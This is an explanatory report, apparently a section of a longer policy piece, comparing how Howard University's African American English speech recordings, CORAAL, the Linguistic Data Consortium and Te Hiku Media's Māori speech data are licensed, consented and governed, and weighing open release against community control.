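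The Howard recordings are well suited to testing this. Since every clip is real, researchers can run a detector over the collection and count every clip it flags as fake as an error. They would not have to create any fakes, but they would need recordings of other speakers made on similar phones for comparison.

Measuring how many fakes a detector misses is more delicate because it requires artificial AAE speech, and the easiest way to get that would be to clone the participants' voices. Washington has not said whether the Howard research does this. Someone could use a leaked clone to impersonate the speaker, so the team should ask those speakers for separate permission, even if the original consent form was broad enough to allow cloning.

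## Other ways to govern a community's speech data

Howard could instead have put its recordings online for anyone to download, licensed them to any company that paid a standard fee, or given them to an organisation that the speakers' communities own. Other speech collections already use each of these approaches. Washington does not seem to have publicly compared them with Howard's.

### CORAAL and the case for open release

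The linguists Tyler Kendall and Charlie Farrington built the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) at the University of Oregon, with support from the university and the US National Science Foundation. It was first released in January 2018 and was the first public collection of recorded AAE. It has about 220 interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, according to Kendall and Farrington's *The Corpus of Regional African American Language* (2023). The team aimed to transcribe 45 to 60 minutes of each interview, so the collection is probably about a third the size of Howard's.

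The case for releasing speech data openly starts with the lack of access to recordings of AAE. Linguists have studied AAE as closely as any variety of American English, but Kendall (2019) wrote in *New Perspectives on African American Language through Public Corpora* that almost all the recordings sat in private collections. Teachers and graduate students outside the original project could rarely hear them, and other researchers could not reanalyse the same speech to test a published claim.

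CORAAL changed that. Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers from it, so the best-known measurement of the racial gap in speech recognition depended on open data. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) used recordings of 156 CORAAL speakers from Washington, D.C., and Detroit to study how two speech recognisers internally represent words such as "test" when the speaker drops the last consonant.

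*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* tested three configurations of Google and OpenAI chatbot models from 2025 on a hundred excerpts from CORAAL. The best one reliably detected five features of AAE grammar, but all three used less AAE than the real speakers when continuing the conversations. Washington hopes for an assistant that speaks AAE, but a model that recognises the dialect will not necessarily use it well. The three researchers work at Columbia University and Ghent University, so under Howard's present rules they would have had to wait for access to its recordings.

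Open release can also involve careful consent. In their chapter of *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management* (2022), Kendall and Farrington describe consent forms with four levels of permission, from use by the research team alone to public acknowledgement by name. Most of the people the team interviewed for the corpus asked to be named. Transcribers marked names, addresses and workplaces in the interviews, and the team bleeped them out. The team also cut one graphic personal story that the speaker had agreed to release.

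Anyone may download CORAAL free for research. Its standard Creative Commons licence bars commercial use and requires users to credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users can also arrange other licences with the team for four of its components, according to Kendall and Farrington's download page, *CORAAL* (2023).

### The Linguistic Data Consortium and paid licences

The Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, distributes speech and text collections under signed agreements. According to its *Licensing* page, non-profit members, government members and all non-members may use the data only for non-commercial research and education. A company that wants to build products with the data has to join as a for-profit member, and it keeps its commercial rights to the data from its membership years after it leaves. Some collections have their own agreements,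 which override these rules.

This model is attractive because every company faces the same published terms. If Howard shared its recordings this way, Apple and Amazon could get them as easily as Google, and everyone could read the terms of Google's licence. Students who could not pay might still get access, since the consortium gives free data to eligible students who submit a proposal and a letter from their adviser.

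A permanent distributor can also look after old recordings. In September 2026 the consortium republished 38 hours of Mandarin telephone calls it had first issued in 1996, with revised transcripts and the audio in a newer format, according to the *LDC September 2026 Newsletter* (2026). A university project may struggle to do this thirty years after its grant has ended.

The HBCU consortium that Washington wants could sell memberships in the same way. The Pennsylvania consortium's general terms distinguish users by membership and commercial purpose, but do not screen their products for harm. A member could use a dataset to route callers by dialect unless that dataset's agreement forbade it. The general terms also give speakers no say in who gets a licence. Howard would have to add both protections, and it should probably not let a company that leaves keep its rights indefinitely.

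### Te Hiku Media and Māori guardianship

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster and technology developer in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Five tribes of the region collectively own it, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. Besides its radio archive, it runs Kōrero Māori, a project that collects recordings to train speech recognisers. By 2022 the project had 505 hours of speech, of which reviewers had checked 148, according to Mahelona's 2022 presentation, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*. The total is close to the size of Howard's dataset.

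Te Hiku describes itself as the recordings' *kaitiaki*, a Māori word close to "guardian". Contributors keep ownership, according to The Spinoff's 2025 article *Reclaiming the future*. The Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence has different versions for different tools. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. Te Hiku may use shared recordings to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, provided the use fits Māori customs and helps revive the language.

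Outside developers can apply to use Te Hiku Media's speech tools, but they must first sign a binding agreement, and they don't receive the recordings used to build them. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language, and anything else that conflicts with Māori control of Māori data. The licence for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, also bars people from using the tool to build Māori language models. Without that rule, a company could run its own audio through Kaituhi and train a competing tool on the transcripts.

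Te Hiku opposes open release, arguing that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public data. Companies with engineers and computing power would gain most, it argues, and then sell the results back to the people who supplied the speech. Howard gives HBCUs a head start for a similar reason. Te Hiku also prioritizes requests from Indigenous communities, according to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, a page on its website.

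The best evidence for community control comes from a speech recogniser that Te Hiku decided not to release. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe a new version that had a lower error rate than the old one. A company judging by the average alone might well have released it, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it had begun to misspell words pronounced the northern way. Many northern speakers say "whakarongo", meaning "listen", with an initial h, and earlier versions had still spelled it correctly. The team added about 90 hours of speech from Kōrero Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages, which fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

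Te Hiku's control has limits. It calls the licence "living" and expects to change it, so contributors have to trust its future decisions as well as its present terms. Kukutai says New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. A licence also covers only the data Te Hiku holds, and OpenAI trained Whisper partly on Māori speech it collected from the web.

### How the terms compare

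| Collection | Owner | Who may use it | Commercial use | What speakers can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard dataset | Howard University | HBCU researchers first, by application | By negotiated licence; Google has one | Whether to take part; no known vote on licences |
| CORAAL | The project at the University of Oregon | Anyone, for research | Not under the standard licence | For interviews made for the corpus, how widely to share them and whether to be named |
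| Linguistic Data Consortium | Varies by dataset | Members, and non-members who sign an agreement | For-profit members, unless a dataset's own terms forbid it | Nothing under the general terms; depends on the original consent |
| Te Hiku Media | Contributors, with Te Hiku as guardian | Te Hiku; approved outsiders may use its tools | No general ban among the published prohibitions; Te Hiku decides | In the Rongo app, whether to share recordings |

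Speakers have little formal power in any of the four. Te Hiku's contributors have the strongest formal position because they keep ownership. Those who belong to the five northern tribes also have a collective share in the organisation.

### Whether restricted access slows improvement

People who favour open release can point to good evidence that more recordings improve speech recognisers. *WAXAL* (2026) further trained three existing recognisers on speech in 19 African languages, then tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Errors fell in all 57 combinations of recogniser and language. *Compiling a Corpus of African American Language from Oral Histories*, a paper on a University of Florida project, attributes the worse performance of speech recognition for African American speakers to a lack of accessible data. If that is right, making developers wait for Howard's recordings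 also makes their Black customers wait longer for better speech recognition.

The gains for AAE would probably be smaller than those for the African languages, because current recognisers already get most AAE words right, whereas one of the three recognisers did not support two of the 19 languages at all before the extra training. CORAAL's history is also a reason for caution. It has been public for almost nine years but has so far been more useful for measuring the gap in error rates than for closing it, and Black speakers still had the highest error rates in all nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested. This is a weak test of open release, though, since CORAAL is fairly small and its standard licence keeps companies from using it in products.

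The best argument for restriction is that nobody can take back a public recording. Kendall and Farrington write that they cannot make users replace old copies when they publish a corrected version of CORAAL. If a speaker changed their mind, copies would likewise remain on strangers' computers. Bleeping out names leaves the rest of the voice unchanged, and voice-cloning software can now imitate a person from a short sample.

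CORAAL's oldest Washington recordings show that speakers can't consent in advance to uses that later technology makes possible. The linguist Ralph Fasold's team made the recordings in 1968 and 1969. Of the 68 speakers in that part of the corpus, 38 were between 12 and 19 years old, so those still alive are about 70 or older. Kendall and Farrington obtained such recordings by arrangement with the researchers who collected them, and withhold speakers' names unless there is documented permission. That is considerate, but nobody could have explained voice cloning to a 12-year-old in 1968. Howard's speakers will face uses that are just as hard to foresee, and a steward that still controls the files can at least refuse some of them. Kendall and Farrington also say that not every dataset should be shared.

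Te Hiku has made rapid progress without releasing its data openly. Leoni and colleagues report that its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and its recogniser's error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku also changed the recogniser's design over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra data alone. It had seven years of government funding and built the software itself. Howard has not announced a recogniser of its own, and AAE speakers mostly use phones from large companies, so keeping those companies out is a bigger disadvantage in Howard's case.

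Howard could avoid much of this problem by using separate rules for testing and training. Koenecke and colleagues needed only about ten hours of Black speech to measure the gap in five companies' systems. Howard could set aside a similar amount from speakers who agreed to this use, run outside recognisers on its own servers and publish the error rates, so that researchers and customers would learn which products work. The recordings would stay on campus unless a company's recogniser ran only on the company's own machines, in which case Howard would have to send the audio under an agreement to delete it.

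Training takes far more speech, and Howard has a stronger case for restricting training use, to keep its bargaining power with companies. That reason does not apply to university researchers outside the HBCUs.

### Whether a university can stand for AAE speakers

Howard's critics could fairly say that the university does not represent AAE speakers, because they cannot remove it from that role. They do not choose its president or trustees, and they hold no share in the dataset. Their interests may also differ from the university's. Howard might want licence income or a good relationship with a technology company when the speakers would rather it refused to share the data. The people who use AAE most, for whom speech recognisers work worst, may have little contact with any university.

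In Howard's defense, AAE speakers have no body like the tribes that own Te Hiku. They have no register and no elected assembly. Kukutai describes the foundations that Māori institutions can build on, including an 1840 treaty with the Crown and legal recognition of the language as a treasure of the Māori people. Most Māori also record a tribal affiliation in the census. If Howard had waited for a similar body to form, companies would have kept collecting Black speech on their own terms. A long-established, Black-led university is a reasonable choice among existing institutions.

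Giving the participants a vote would only partly solve the problem, because about 530 volunteers cannot represent millions of people either. Te Hiku has a milder version of this problem. It answers to five northern tribes, but Kōrero Māori has gathered speech from around New Zealand, including from people whose tribes have no share in the organisation.

Researchers have tested few alternatives. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* reviewed 44 publications, 31 from machine learning and language processing, 11 from human-computer interaction and 2 from linguistics. None of the 31 let a community define fairness or lead an audit. The review described both community consent and participatory governance as underdeveloped across the whole set. This is good evidence that researchers have rarely tried community control, but there were too few attempts to show whether it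 would produce better speech recognisers or fairer licences.

The review cites the Howard project and Māori practice as examples of ethical data collection, and it describes "data sovereignty" as remaining with HBCUs. Its source for Howard is a 2023 post about the plan by Heldreth, a Google employee. The post supports the claim that Howard owns the data, but not that the speakers control it. The review also recommends giving communities a role at six stages, from defining the problem to overseeing a system after its release. Howard did well at the early stages, holding community events and using a Black-owned transcription company, but participants have no known role in the later ones.

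Howard can be a good trustee for AAE speakers without claiming to represent them, but someone needs to be able to object to its decisions. A panel of participants, chosen by lot and able to block a licence, would cost little to run and would come closer to including the "moms and the fathers" whom Washington wanted in discussions of AI. Its members would still not represent everyone who uses AAE, but they would have a personal stake in each decision.

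A cooperative would go further by giving speakers a share of the money. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that an Indigenous data cooperative could pay communities and speed up research. Running Wolf also said that companies are not legally required to pay communities for their data, so Howard would have to write any such payment into its licences. The payments might be small. If Howard sold a licence for $100,000 and divided it all among 530 speakers, each would get about $189, and nothing would be left for storage or security.

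In November 2026, Howard University announced a pilot with AXM Technologies, a company that records rights and permissions for material used in AI. The partners will try to establish who has the right to authorise AI use of newspaper collections at Howard's Moorland-Spingarn Research Center. The pilot is the university's project, and the announcement does not name Washington. Archie Davis, AXM's chief executive, said that institutions have to settle which uses to allow and "on whose authority". Copyright records and donors' agreements may show who has that authority over newspapers, but for voice recordings the answer has to start from what each speaker agreed to. A public record of every licence would let speakers check whether Howard had kept to those agreements.
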